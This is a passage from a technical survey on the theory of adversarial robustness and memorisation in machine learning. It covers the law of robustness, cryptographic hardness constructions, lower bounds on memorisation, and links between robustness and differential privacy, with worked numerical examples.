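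The Lipschitz constant can be misleading for classifiers, because doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles the constant without changing any answers. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes. It proves that if a classifier's training error is ε below the lowest true error rate that any classifier of its kind can achieve, then in high dimensions its average distance is at most about √(p/(nd))/ε, so fitting the labels while keeping this distance large again takes about nd weights. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances.

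Having enough weights does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and others on random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. In the setting they studied, these models are not robust at any size.

### What the law says about new inputs

The law applies only to models that fit noise in their training labels. If the true rule is simple, a small model can learn it without fitting the noise and be robust with far fewer than nd weights. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training before the model fits the noise could make a large network unnecessary. Early stopping helps in practice, because long adversarial training can keep improving robustness on the training images while reducing it on new ones.

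A large Lipschitz constant is also weak evidence of how a network behaves on typical inputs, because it measures the steepest slope anywhere, which might occur only near a few mislabelled training images. Conversely, a network that resists attacks on its training images can still often fail on attacked new images, as the CIFAR-10 network did when it classified only 47% of them correctly. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between their law and robustness on new data "a fantastic open problem".

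*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) takes up this problem. Suppose the noise level is 0.10 and a model reaches a training error of 0.02. If an attacker can change its output by at most 0.05, its training error under attack is at most (√0.02 + 0.05)² ≈ 0.037. Its error on new data is at least 0.10 even without an attack, because no model can predict random noise. Robustness on the training data therefore looks better than it is. But the gap between training error and error on new data comes from fitting noise, and it does not show that a larger network would do better on new inputs. The paper's Lipschitz bound for arbitrary data is again of order n^(1/d), which is too weak to matter for images.

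The result of von Berg and colleagues comes closer, because their average covers all inputs from the distribution, including new ones. If a classifier with about n weights fits noisy labels, new inputs must on average be close to a point where its answer changes, at a distance of order 1/√d. This limits robustness outside the training set, but only for classifiers that fit the noise. The result gives no minimum size for a network that is trained to be robust and does not fit the noisy labels.

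## Theorems on the computation that robustness needs

Even with enough data and a large enough network, a training algorithm has to find the right weights. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) raised the possibility that for some tasks a robust classifier exists and the training data are enough to identify it, but every algorithm that could find it takes too long.

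This can happen because relatively few examples can rule out a huge number of wrong classifiers. Suppose a task has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate classifiers, one of which makes no errors under attack. A candidate that an attacker can fool on more than 1% of inputs has a probability of at most 0.99ⁿ of making no errors under attack on n random examples. With 70,000 examples, the chance that any such candidate survives is at most about 1 in 30,000. The data are therefore enough to identify a robust classifier, but no computer could check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates one by one.

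Bubeck and colleagues prove a general version, in which the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the Gaussian task that Schmidt and colleagues studied, the bound is about d examples for inputs of d numbers. For photographs, if a neural network with m weights and ℓ layers could generate them, the bound is roughly mℓ examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With 100 million weights and 50 layers, that is 5 billion examples, far more than the 14 million images in the full ImageNet, although fewer may be enough in practice.

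### A task that defeats learning from averages

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn showed that computation can be the obstacle to robustness by constructing a task that is hard in the statistical query model. A learner in this model can query only averages over the data, such as the average brightness of a pixel in one class, and each answer has a small error. Gradient descent fits this description because it uses gradients averaged over the data.

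In this task, the two classes differ only along a few hidden directions of a d-dimensional space, and in every other direction both are Gaussian noise. Along each hidden direction, the classes cluster around different points, but their mean, mean square, mean cube and many further averages match those of a Gaussian. Someone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes robustly. Finding those directions from data is difficult because nearly every average looks the same as for pure noise, and the number of possible sets of directions is exponential in a power of d.

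So far the task is hard even without an attacker. The last step makes ordinary learning easy by appending a number to each input, 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other. A linear classifier can read the label from this number, but an attacker who may change the input by more than ρ can erase it. Robust learning then takes exponentially many queries, even if the errors in the answers are exponentially small.

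The theorem does not cover methods that examine individual examples, such as comparing a new input with its nearest neighbours. Bubeck and colleagues believed the task was hard for such methods too but could not prove it.

### Hiding the label behind a secret key

Six months later, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restricted model with a cryptographic assumption that covers every efficient algorithm. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. In the paper's classification task, one class consists of random strings and the other of the generator's outputs.

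A robust classifier exists because the outputs are rare. With 500-bit seeds and 1,000-bit outputs, at most 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings are outputs. Suppose an attacker may flip any 50 bits, and the classifier answers "generated" whenever a string is within 50 bits of an output. The attacker can make it misjudge a random string only if that string was already within 100 bits of an output. The chance of this is less than one in two billion.

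The generator's key is a pair of large primes with product N. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise the generator's outputs, but doing so without them is hard under the quadratic residuosity assumption. This is roughly the assumption that nobody can efficiently tell which numbers are remainders of perfect squares after division by N. As before, an added copy of the label makes ordinary learning easy.

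*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) shows that the robust classifier in this construction is efficient only against a fixed, small number of changes. The primes help it recognise exact outputs but not altered ones, so it has to try undoing every possible set of changes. For a 1,000-bit string, that means trying about 167 million sets if up to three bits were flipped, and more than 10²³ if up to ten were.

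Their own construction avoids the problem. It uses a pseudorandom function F_k, which maps a string x to 0 or 1 using a secret key k. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random bits. Each input consists of a copy of the label, the string x and a last bit. The last bit is F_k(x) in class 0 and its opposite in class 1. The attacker sets the copy of the label to 0.

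| Class | F_k(x), not shown to the learner | Original input | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 0110 1 | 0 0110 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 0110 0 | 0 0110 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 1011 0 | 0 1011 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 1011 1 | 0 1011 1 |

A classifier that reads the first bit is always right before the attack, but afterwards telling the classes apart requires knowing F_k(x). If x were only four bits long, a learner could memorise the function's value for all 16 strings. With 128-bit strings, even a billion training examples almost certainly don't include the x in a new input, so any efficiently learned classifier does no better than guessing.

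Yet the training data determine the key. Each example reveals one value of the function, and a wrong key gives the same value about half the time. With a 128-bit key, 150 examples leave a one in four million chance that any wrong key fits them all. But trying every key at a billion billion per second would take about 11 trillion years.

In this simple version, an attacker could also flip the last bit and turn an input into a genuine member of the other class. Degwekar and colleagues prevent this with an error-correcting code, which stores x and the last bit with enough redundancy to recover them after many changes. For inputs of m bits, the classifier that uses the key withstands m/8 flipped bits, or 100 for an 800-bit input, whereas a single flipped bit defeats any classifier that an efficient algorithm can learn.

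The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Most of cryptography depends on this assumption. A variant replaces F_k with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute. A robust classifier then exists but takes too long to run, even for someone who knows what it is. Such functions exist without any cryptographic assumption, although generating the data may then be as slow as running the classifier.

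### Whether photographs could be like this

These tasks are artificial. They include an easy, fragile copy of the label and encrypt the robust evidence, and nothing suggests that photographs hide robust evidence in this way. The label copy resembles the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs, which predict the label but change easily. The encrypted evidence is a weaker analogy, because people can recognise the objects in photographs.

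Another construction by Degwekar and colleagues needs no planted label. One class is a random set of binary strings defined by linear equations, and the other is the same strings with every bit flipped. A learner can easily separate the classes by solving linear equations. If an attacker flips a few bits at random, some of the equations the learner has to solve are wrong. This problem is called learning parity with noise, and cryptographers believe it is hard. An efficient learner can even produce new examples of both classes and still fail to classify the altered ones. This task is more natural, but it still comes from cryptography.

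Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can learn, the task could be used to build a one-way function. Such a task with some further properties would yield a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised to get encryption out of ordinary image classification, so they suggest that efficient algorithms for learning robust classifiers on natural tasks exist but researchers have not yet found them.

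That is a reasonable guess, but the converse uses a demanding definition of "hard", in which a single efficient attack must reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. CIFAR-10 is not hard in that sense, since the best certified networks do far better than guessing at 8/255. The practical difficulty is getting from there to human performance. The converse does not rule out that this takes an enormous amount of computation, and Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of 10³⁰ operations suggests that it does with current methods.

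A hardness theorem for photographs would need three things that nobody has. The first is a mathematical description of natural images, and Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn note that researchers do not agree on one. The description would have to cover images of every size, because an algorithm's efficiency is measured by how its running time grows with the size of the input. The second is a proof that an efficient robust classifier exists for these images. Human vision is good evidence for this but doesn't prove it. The third is a reduction that turns any fast algorithm for learning such a classifier into a fast algorithm for a problem believed to be hard.

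### When the attacker lacks computing power

Computationally hard problems can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs tasks in which adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them. The main tool is the digital signature. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one takes too much computation.

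The construction starts from a classifier that small changes can fool:

1. Attach a short signature to every input.
2. Before classifying an input, check its signature, and reject the input if the signature is invalid.
3. Use a new pair of keys for each input and attach the public key too, so the classifier needs no outside information.
4. Store the public key in an error-correcting code, so an attacker cannot replace it with their own without changing too much of the input.

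An attacker who alters the input would have to forge a new signature. With unlimited computing power, they could try every signature until one worked, and because signatures are short, the total change would still be small. The classifier is therefore secure only against attackers with realistic resources. Garg and colleagues also designed a two-class task in which the classifier is not allowed to reject any input. Efficient attackers almost never succeed on this task, but attackers with unlimited computing power make the classifier's answers worthless.

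The signature protects the input but does not make the classifier more robust. A camera could sign its photographs to stop later tampering, but it would also sign a photograph of a road sign with an adversarial sticker on it. Computational hardness does not always prevent attacks either. Garg and colleagues cite a proof by Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody that, for inputs made of independent parts, an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only a small share of the parts. It is not known whether this approach to defence can work for ordinary images.

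The result affects how to interpret the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. A certificate has to rule out all adversarial examples, including those that nobody could ever find. If some networks have such examples, their certified accuracy will stay below the accuracy they keep under any real attack. Garg and colleagues therefore suggest developing certificates against attackers with limited computing power, which might prove more about existing defences. They also show that a network can be more robust to these attackers than to unlimited ones only if some problems are hard on average, so this kind of defence always depends on an assumption about computation.

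### Lattice results and the assumptions

Lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, appear in these theorems in only one place. Degwekar and colleagues give a second version of their noisy-equations task based on learning with errors, a lattice problem in which the equations use remainders modulo a large prime and each has a small error.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that in August 2026 an OpenAI model proved a related problem, the closest vector problem, hard to solve even approximately. The problem is to find the point in a lattice (a regular grid of points) nearest to a given point. The proof shows that this is hard for some lattices, but learning with errors has to be hard for random ones, so the proof does not establish that learning with errors is hard.

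Attacks on lattices would matter more, but these tasks use unstructured random matrices, so an attack that worked only on lattices with extra algebraic structure would not affect them. Even a complete break of learning with errors would remove only one version of one construction. The task with the secret key works with any one-way function, and the signatures need only a sufficiently strong one-way function.

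### What AI-generated proofs change

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 103 of the 372 groups of results, including 40 in theoretical computer science.

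None of the 103 titles concerns adversarial robustness or privacy. The one closest to learning theory is about how much memory and data a learner needs for one kind of regression. Another is about how sensitive a family of simple classifiers is to input changes on average, not in the worst case. The selection leaves out 269 groups, which may include something more relevant.

AI has also proved limits on computation that people had failed to prove for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs that VP ≠ VNP by Anthropic and OpenAI, both released on 23 November. This is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm. The proofs show that computing the permanent, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications.

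Proving that one-way functions exist is harder still. It would imply P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP would not be enough to imply it, since a problem can be hard in rare cases and easy in typical ones. For robustness, such a proof would only remove the assumption behind the hardness of the artificial tasks, and researchers would learn nothing more about photographs. They would learn more from a proof that one-way functions do not exist because, by Degwekar and colleagues' converse, no task with an efficient robust classifier could then be hard to learn in their strong sense. That result would also break most cryptography, and few researchers expect it.

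### Questions that still need a definition

AI systems that prove theorems can help only with precisely stated questions, and only some questions about robustness have been stated precisely.

| Question | Precise? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is this network right at every point within this radius of this image? | yes | a short enough proof |
| Can robust classifiers be efficient to run but infeasible to learn? | yes | a proof that one-way functions exist |
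| Is the logarithm in the law of robustness for two-layer networks necessary? | yes | a proof either way |
| Can an efficient algorithm learn to classify photographs robustly? | no | a definition of photographs and of harmless changes |
| Can a chatbot resist every jailbreak? | no | a definition of harmful output |

In May 2018, Bubeck and colleagues asked how large a change the best possible classifier must withstand before an efficient algorithm is sure to find one that withstands a change of size 1. The construction with the secret key soon showed that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm is sure to find such a classifier even when the best one withstands changes as large as the inputs, up to a constant factor.

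The question about a single network is the most practical of the precisely stated questions. The NP-hardness of verification suggests that some proofs of robustness have to be very long, but an AI system might find short proofs for particular networks by finding structure that current verifiers don't detect.

For photographs, researchers could define the classification task with a fixed image generator that draws a picture of a requested class. The generator specifies exactly how likely each picture is and what its label should be, so whether a network of a given size can classify 90% of these pictures correctly under attack becomes a mathematical question. The definition must also specify when the label changes, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that some changes within the radius alter what a picture shows. A theorem about generated pictures would apply to real photographs only if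 the two are similar in the ways that matter for robustness, which researchers would have to test by experiment.

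## Theorems on when accurate learning must memorise

Several theorems show that, on some kinds of data, any algorithm that stores too little about its training examples makes more mistakes than it needs to. On such data, better training methods cannot remove memorisation without losing accuracy.

### Rare subgroups

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learning algorithm must memorise to be accurate when the data consists of many subgroups, some common and some rare. The algorithm doesn't know in advance how common each subgroup is, and can't reliably label a subgroup until it has seen an example from it.

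Suppose an algorithm trains on 1,000 labelled photographs of insects to classify species as pests or harmless. One labelled photograph of a species is enough to recognise it from then on, but other species give no clue to its label. The example has two kinds of species.

| | Number of species | Chance that a photograph shows a given species | Species that appear exactly once in training | Their share of future photographs |
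|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 184 | 18.4% |
| Very rare | 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

An algorithm that ignores the 684 species with one photograph each has to guess their labels in future photographs, and half of its guesses are wrong. This raises its error rate from 34%, the best possible here, to 43%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 184 uncommon species. But an algorithm can't tell from a single photograph whether a species is uncommon or very rare, so to avoid the increase it has to store all 684 labels, including 500 that are almost useless.

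In general, Feldman proves that an algorithm's error is at least the best possible error plus τ times the number of lone examples it gets wrong, where τ is the expected share of future data from a subgroup that appeared once. In the insect case, τ is 0.00027 and guessing gets 342 of the 684 lone examples wrong, which gives the extra 9 percentage points.

The loss can also be large for more realistic frequencies. Under Zipf's law, the second most common subgroup is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 examples from 50,000 such subgroups, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. If there are ten equally likely labels, failing to learn from these examples adds about 7 percentage points to the lowest possible error of about 15%. The loss is negligible if no subgroup has a frequency near one over the number of examples, as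 would be the case if the 500 uncommon insects did not exist.

The theorem extends to mislabelled examples. If a lone example's label is probably right, the best strategy is to trust it, so an accurate algorithm also memorises some wrong labels.

Feldman's theorem assumes that one example improves predictions for the rest of its subgroup. Feldman shows that this holds for nearest-neighbour methods on well-separated subgroups and for some linear classifiers, and argues that it probably holds for deep networks. Experiments on ImageNet support this, since removing memorised images reduced accuracy by a few points. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds further support with a test in which an image model trained with memorisation suppressed failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images.

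### Why a private algorithm cannot use a single example

Differential privacy limits how much one training example can raise a model's chance of answering correctly, including when that example is the only text containing a fact. Suppose a training photograph could have any of 1,000 labels and the other training data give no clue to the right one. A non-private model could store the label, but a private model with ε = 2 is right at most about 0.7% of the time (plus δ).

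Differential privacy reduces accuracy more for groups with less data or more variety. Feldman calculated the loss of accuracy for ten-label problems under Zipf's law, with a privacy guarantee of ε ≈ 1.8 and a negligible δ.

| Subgroups | Training examples | Best possible error | Minimum added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

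If a dataset combines 50,000 examples from a majority with 10,000 from an equally varied minority, private training therefore reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the minority as for the majority. This may explain part of the gap between private models such as VaultGemma and ordinary ones, but we can't use the theorem to calculate how much without knowing the subgroups in the training data.

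Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found a sharp error threshold for learners that minimise an average loss that is convex, meaning it has no misleading local minima. Below this threshold, every algorithm that uses its data efficiently lets an observer identify a constant share of the training examples. For p between 1 and 2, where p sets how the problem measures distance, the threshold is also the lowest error that a differentially private algorithm can reach. So in these problems, a data-efficient learner that is even slightly more accurate than the best private one exposes many of its examples. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

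### Keeping irrelevant details

Storing one of ten labels takes only about 3.3 bits, far less than storing a leaked email. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks in which an accurate model must retain nearly everything about some examples, including details that are useless for the task.

One task simplifies next-word prediction. Each subgroup has its own hidden string of random bits. A training example consists of the subgroup's number and the start of its string, cut off at a random point, with some bits flipped by noise. The model later gets another opening segment from the same subgroup's string and has to predict the next bit.

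| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Hidden string | 1 0 1 **1** 0 0 1 0 |
| Training copy | 1 0 1 **0** 0 0 1 |
| New opening | 1 0 1 ? |

The model's best answer here is 0, the fourth bit of its copy, although the true bit is 1. With only one copy, there is no way to identify the wrong bits, so the model has to store the whole copy, including the errors.

The proof treats learning as a game between two players. Alice sees the training example and sends Bob a message, which stands for the trained model. Bob sees the new opening and predicts the next bit. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob will have to predict, and the bits before it don't help him predict it, so he can do well only if the message contains nearly the whole example. For noise-free strings of 1,000 bits, the average example has about 500 bits. If Bob's error rate is one percentage point above the best possible, the message must hold at least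 430 bits of information about the example.

When noise flips 10% of the bits, a 500-bit copy contains about 235 bits of information about the noise alone. As the model's error approaches the lowest possible, the model must retain nearly all of that information too. If there are as many equally common subgroups as examples, about 37% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup, so the total information the model must retain grows in proportion to both the number of examples and their length.

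Another task is closer to image recognition. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 clusters of inputs with 10,000 yes-or-no features each. Each cluster fixes about 600 features at random, and the rest are coin flips for each input. Two inputs from the same cluster agree on about 5,300 features, and two from different clusters on about 5,000, give or take 50. A model that stores one example per cluster can therefore label new inputs by finding the closest match. But one example isn't enough to determine which 600 features are fixed. Brown and colleagues prove that in tasks like this an accurate model must retain a constant fraction of all the features, most of them irrelevant.

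With 20 examples per cluster, nearly every irrelevant feature would vary among the examples. The model could then store 20 of the fixed features, which takes about 290 bits, and discard the rest. An input from another cluster would match all 20 only about once in a million.

These theorems measure information in the model but don't show that an attacker can extract it. In experiments on synthetic clusters, however, Brown and colleagues queried trained classifiers and recovered on average over 97% of the bits in examples that were alone in their cluster.

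None of this proves that a language model has to memorise phone numbers. The argument applies only to details that the learner can't recognise as irrelevant, and a developer who knows that phone numbers don't matter for a task can delete them before training. The proofs also assume that subgroups are independent, but in real text, learning about one subgroup often helps with another. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of their results to hold without that assumption.

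### How the requirement falls with more data

The 2020 bounds count only subgroups with a single example in the dataset. If 50,000 subgroups are equally common, a dataset of 50,000 examples has about 18,400 such subgroups, but a dataset of 541,000 has only about 11, so the bound nearly vanishes. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, show that the amount of memorisation required falls much more gradually as the dataset grows.

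In the main task, the model sees n examples from a cluster in d dimensions, a Gaussian cloud around an unknown centre, and must decide whether a new point comes from that cluster or from background noise. The examples are just similar enough to each other that a single one makes accurate classification possible.

The proof starts from the data processing inequality. A model gets all its information about the cluster from the training data, so it can't hold more information about a new example than about those data. When the new example and the training data are only weakly related, a *strong* data processing inequality limits the model's information about the new example to at most a small fraction ρ of its information about the training data. For instance, if each bit of a training example agrees with the matching bit of a new example 55% of the time, their correlation is 0.1 and ρ is its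 square, 0.01. Each bit of information about the new example then requires at least 100 bits about the training example.

If d = 10,000 and matching coordinates of two examples have a correlation of 0.05, then ρ = 0.05² = 0.0025. An error rate of 1% requires about 6.5 bits of information about a new example from the cluster. With one training example, the model must therefore hold at least 6.5/0.0025 = 2,600 bits about that example. Another strong data processing inequality implies that at most 5% of these bits can be legitimate information about the cluster's centre, so at least 2,470 bits are specific to the training example.

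As the number of examples n grows, their average becomes more closely related to a new point, and the minimum number of bits falls in proportion to 1/n. The minimum is about 247 bits in total for ten examples and 25 for a hundred. When n is a constant, it is on the order of d bits.

A simple algorithm comes close to this minimum when n is well below √d. It averages the examples and keeps only about d/n coordinates of the average. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the model needs fewer coordinates to recognise the cluster.

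How quickly the memorisation requirement falls depends on the task. For clusters with fixed yes-or-no features, each additional example cuts the requirement to about a quarter, because it halves the number of irrelevant features that still look fixed. For a yes-or-no version of the Gaussian task, the requirement falls as 1/n at first and drops to almost nothing once n is well above √d, when a majority vote recovers the centre exactly. Feldman and colleagues don't know whether the Gaussian requirement also drops faster at that point, or whether the requirement falls more slowly than 1/n for some natural tasks.

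They also prove a version for many clusters at once, in which each cluster adds to the total according to how many examples it has. For 50,000 equally common clusters with about 11 examples each, the older bound is close to zero. Under the new bound, the model must still retain roughly an eleventh of what it would need with one example per cluster, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### What more data can replace

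In these tasks, collecting more examples of a subgroup reduces the need to memorise the existing ones. If a hospital has one patient with a rare disease, an accurate model may have to retain a lot about that patient. With ten such patients from several hospitals, the minimum it must retain in the Gaussian task falls to a tenth in total, or a hundredth per patient.

But the extra data have to come from the same subgroup. With 10,000 insect photographs instead of 1,000, hardly any of the 500 uncommon species would still appear exactly once, while the number of very rare species that appear once would rise from 500 to about 4,950. Ignoring all of these very rare species would now add only about 0.25 points to the overall error, so a developer who cares about average accuracy could do so.

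That is much less acceptable if the subgroups are people. Someone with a one-in-a-million combination of conditions may resemble no one else in any dataset. The developer can let the model memorise that person's record or accept that it will do badly for similar patients, and average accuracy barely reflects those errors.

### Real text and generative models

Nobody has measured how well real text fits these models of data. That would require knowing how common the subgroups are, how much one example helps with the rest of its subgroup, and how much irrelevant detail the text contains that a learner can't recognise as irrelevant. Counting topics or authors is not enough, because Feldman's subgroups depend on how the network represents its inputs and need not match any human category. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, also describes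 it as unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

Feldman and colleagues argue that their task arises inside language models. A language model classifies each context by its likely next token, similar contexts lie close together in its internal representation, and many of the resulting clusters are rare. This is plausible, but it is an argument by analogy. Researchers could test it by training models on one, two, four and more documents about the same obscure subject, then measuring the models' accuracy on new documents about it and how much they memorised. If memorisation fell roughly as 1/n with the number of documents n, at equal accuracy, that would support the Gaussian model. A much faster fall would suggest that text is more like the clusters with fixed features.

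The theorems also concern predictions, which are either right or wrong. They could apply to a language model's choice of the next token, but a generator of whole texts or images needs a different measure of accuracy, such as how closely the distribution of its outputs matches that of real texts or images. There seems to be no general lower bound on how much such a generator must memorise. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), theoretical work on memorisation by generators has mostly dealt with continuous data such as images, and much less with language.

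*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) calculates how closely the outputs of a simple linear generator resemble the nearest training example, on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy. If the inputs have very many dimensions and training uses no regularisation, the resemblance falls from 1 for a single training example to about 0.12 for a thousand. This result covers only one kind of generator, and a lower bound would have to cover every generator that is accurate enough, including those nobody has designed yet.

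## Results that connect robustness and privacy

A model that handles medical scans may need to be both robust and private, but researchers have mostly studied the two goals separately. Some theorems link the two goals, because the inequality that defines differential privacy also limits how far an attacker can shift a result. In experiments, training for one goal has sometimes helped the other and sometimes harmed it.

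### Treating pixels as private records

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) applies the definition of differential privacy to a single prediction instead of a trained model. It treats the image as the database and its pixel values, rather than people, as the records. Two images count as neighbours if they differ by at most L in a chosen norm.

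Their system, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or an early layer and averages the network's scores over many noisy runs. Let s_k(x) be the average score of class k, between 0 and 1. If the noisy prediction is (ε, δ)-differentially private in this sense, then for every altered image x′ within distance L,

s_k(x) ≤ e^ε · s_k(x′) + δ.

This follows from applying the definition to the event that the score exceeds t, then integrating over t from 0 to 1.

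Suppose class A wins and class B comes second. The inequality implies that A's score after an attack is at least (s_A − δ)/e^ε. With x and x′ swapped, it implies that B's score is at most e^ε · s_B + δ. The answer cannot change if A's lower bound is above B's upper bound, which is the case when

s_A > e^(2ε) · s_B + (1 + e^ε)δ.

With ε = 0.7, δ = 0.06 and scores of 0.80 for A and 0.15 for B, an attack cannot lower A's score below 0.367 or raise B's above 0.362, so the prediction stays A. If the noise on each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.5, this guarantee holds within an ℓ2 radius of about 0.14. A δ of 0.06 would be far too large for protecting people's records, but here it only loosens the bounds. For the same numbers, Cohen and colleagues' exact formula for randomised smoothing gives a radius of 0.47.

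Lecuyer and colleagues reached 60% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The noise their method adds lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 8.5 and 9.2 percentage points.

PixelDP's guarantee covers the pixels of the image that the network is classifying, so it does not protect the training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that training with a noise layer like PixelDP's made membership inference easier.

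### Estimators that tolerate bad training data

In statistics, a robust estimator stays close to the right answer even if someone has corrupted part of the data it learns from. This is different from resistance to adversarial examples, which are altered inputs to a trained model. Several theorems connect statistical robustness to differential privacy.

The median is a robust estimator. Suppose nine salaries, in thousands, are 21, 24, 26, 29, 30, 32, 35, 38 and 40. Replacing the 40 with 1,000 raises the mean from about 31 to 137 but leaves the median at 30. No single replacement can move the median below 29 or above 32. In 2009, Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei proposed building private estimators from robust ones like the median.

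Publishing the plain median of a set of salaries is not private, since it can reveal someone's exact salary. The median is also unstable on some datasets. If four people earn 0 and five earn 100, changing one salary from 100 to 0 moves the median from 100 to 0. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) points out that privacy has to hold for every dataset, while robustness only makes sense under assumptions about where the data come from.

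A private version scores each possible answer by how many records must change to make it the median. For the nine salaries, 30 has a score of 0, 29 and 32 have a score of 1, and 100 has a score of 5. The algorithm picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to a weight of e^(−ε·score/2). Changing one record changes every score by at most 1, so each weight and the sum of the weights change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and each answer's probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 2 and the whole numbers from 0 to 100 as possible answers, the result is between 26 and 35 about 77% of the time. More data makes the algorithm more accurate, because making a distant answer the median then takes more changes.

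Samuel Hopkins and others extended this approach to many other estimators in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022). Hilal Asi and others proved a close equivalence between robustness and privacy for problems with few dimensions in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023). The lowest error that an ε-private algorithm can achieve on n records is about the same, ignoring constants, as the lowest error achievable when a fraction log(n)/(nε) of the records is corrupt. For 10,000 records and ε = 1, that is about nine corrupt records.

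A likely reason is that the scoring method rarely picks any answer that takes many more than log(n)/ε changes to reach, even if there are thousands of such answers. The private answer is therefore almost always one that a few corrupt records could have produced, and a robust estimator keeps such answers close to the truth. In many dimensions there are exponentially more wrong answers, so privacy is harder to achieve.

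The reverse direction, from privacy to robustness, is simpler. Suppose a private algorithm with ε = 1 and δ = 0 gives a bad answer once in a million runs. Changing ten records can raise that chance to at most e¹⁰ in a million, or 2.2%, so the algorithm tolerates ten bad records. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses both directions, the first to build private algorithms and the second to prove limits on efficient ones.

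The equivalence between robust and private estimation has exceptions even in statistics. Hopkins and others describe problems where the best robust estimator does not directly yield the best private one. The equivalence also concerns estimates such as means and medians, not the weights of deep networks. Training a network privately does give it some protection against tampering with its training data, but none against attacks on its later inputs.

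### Membership leakage under adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a neighbourhood around each training image, which can increase that image's influence on the network. Song and colleagues tested whether this makes membership inference easier. Their attacker guesses that an example was in the training set if the network's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. They tried this on the original example and on an adversarially altered copy. The table shows the better of the two attack results for each network, along with the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one.

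| Data | Inference, ordinary training | Inference, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, training data | Robust accuracy, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale faces | 55.9% | 68.8% | 99.0% | 77.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.1% | 64.5% | 96.9% | 68.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | 96.1% | 46.6% |
| Phone motion sensors | 55.4% | 60.1% | 92.5% | 73.8% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the attacker's advantage over guessing from 0.15 to 0.51. The gap in robust accuracy between training images and new ones can explain most of this, since someone who guessed "member" whenever an adversarial attack failed would be right 74.7% of the time. Training against larger perturbations also raised membership inference accuracy, from 66.5% at 2/255 to 75.7% at 8/255.

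Training for certified robustness with interval bounds raised membership inference accuracy on the faces to 76.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack's accuracy was 50.6% to 52.7% with three certified training methods, lower than with ordinary training, because the networks fitted even their training data poorly.

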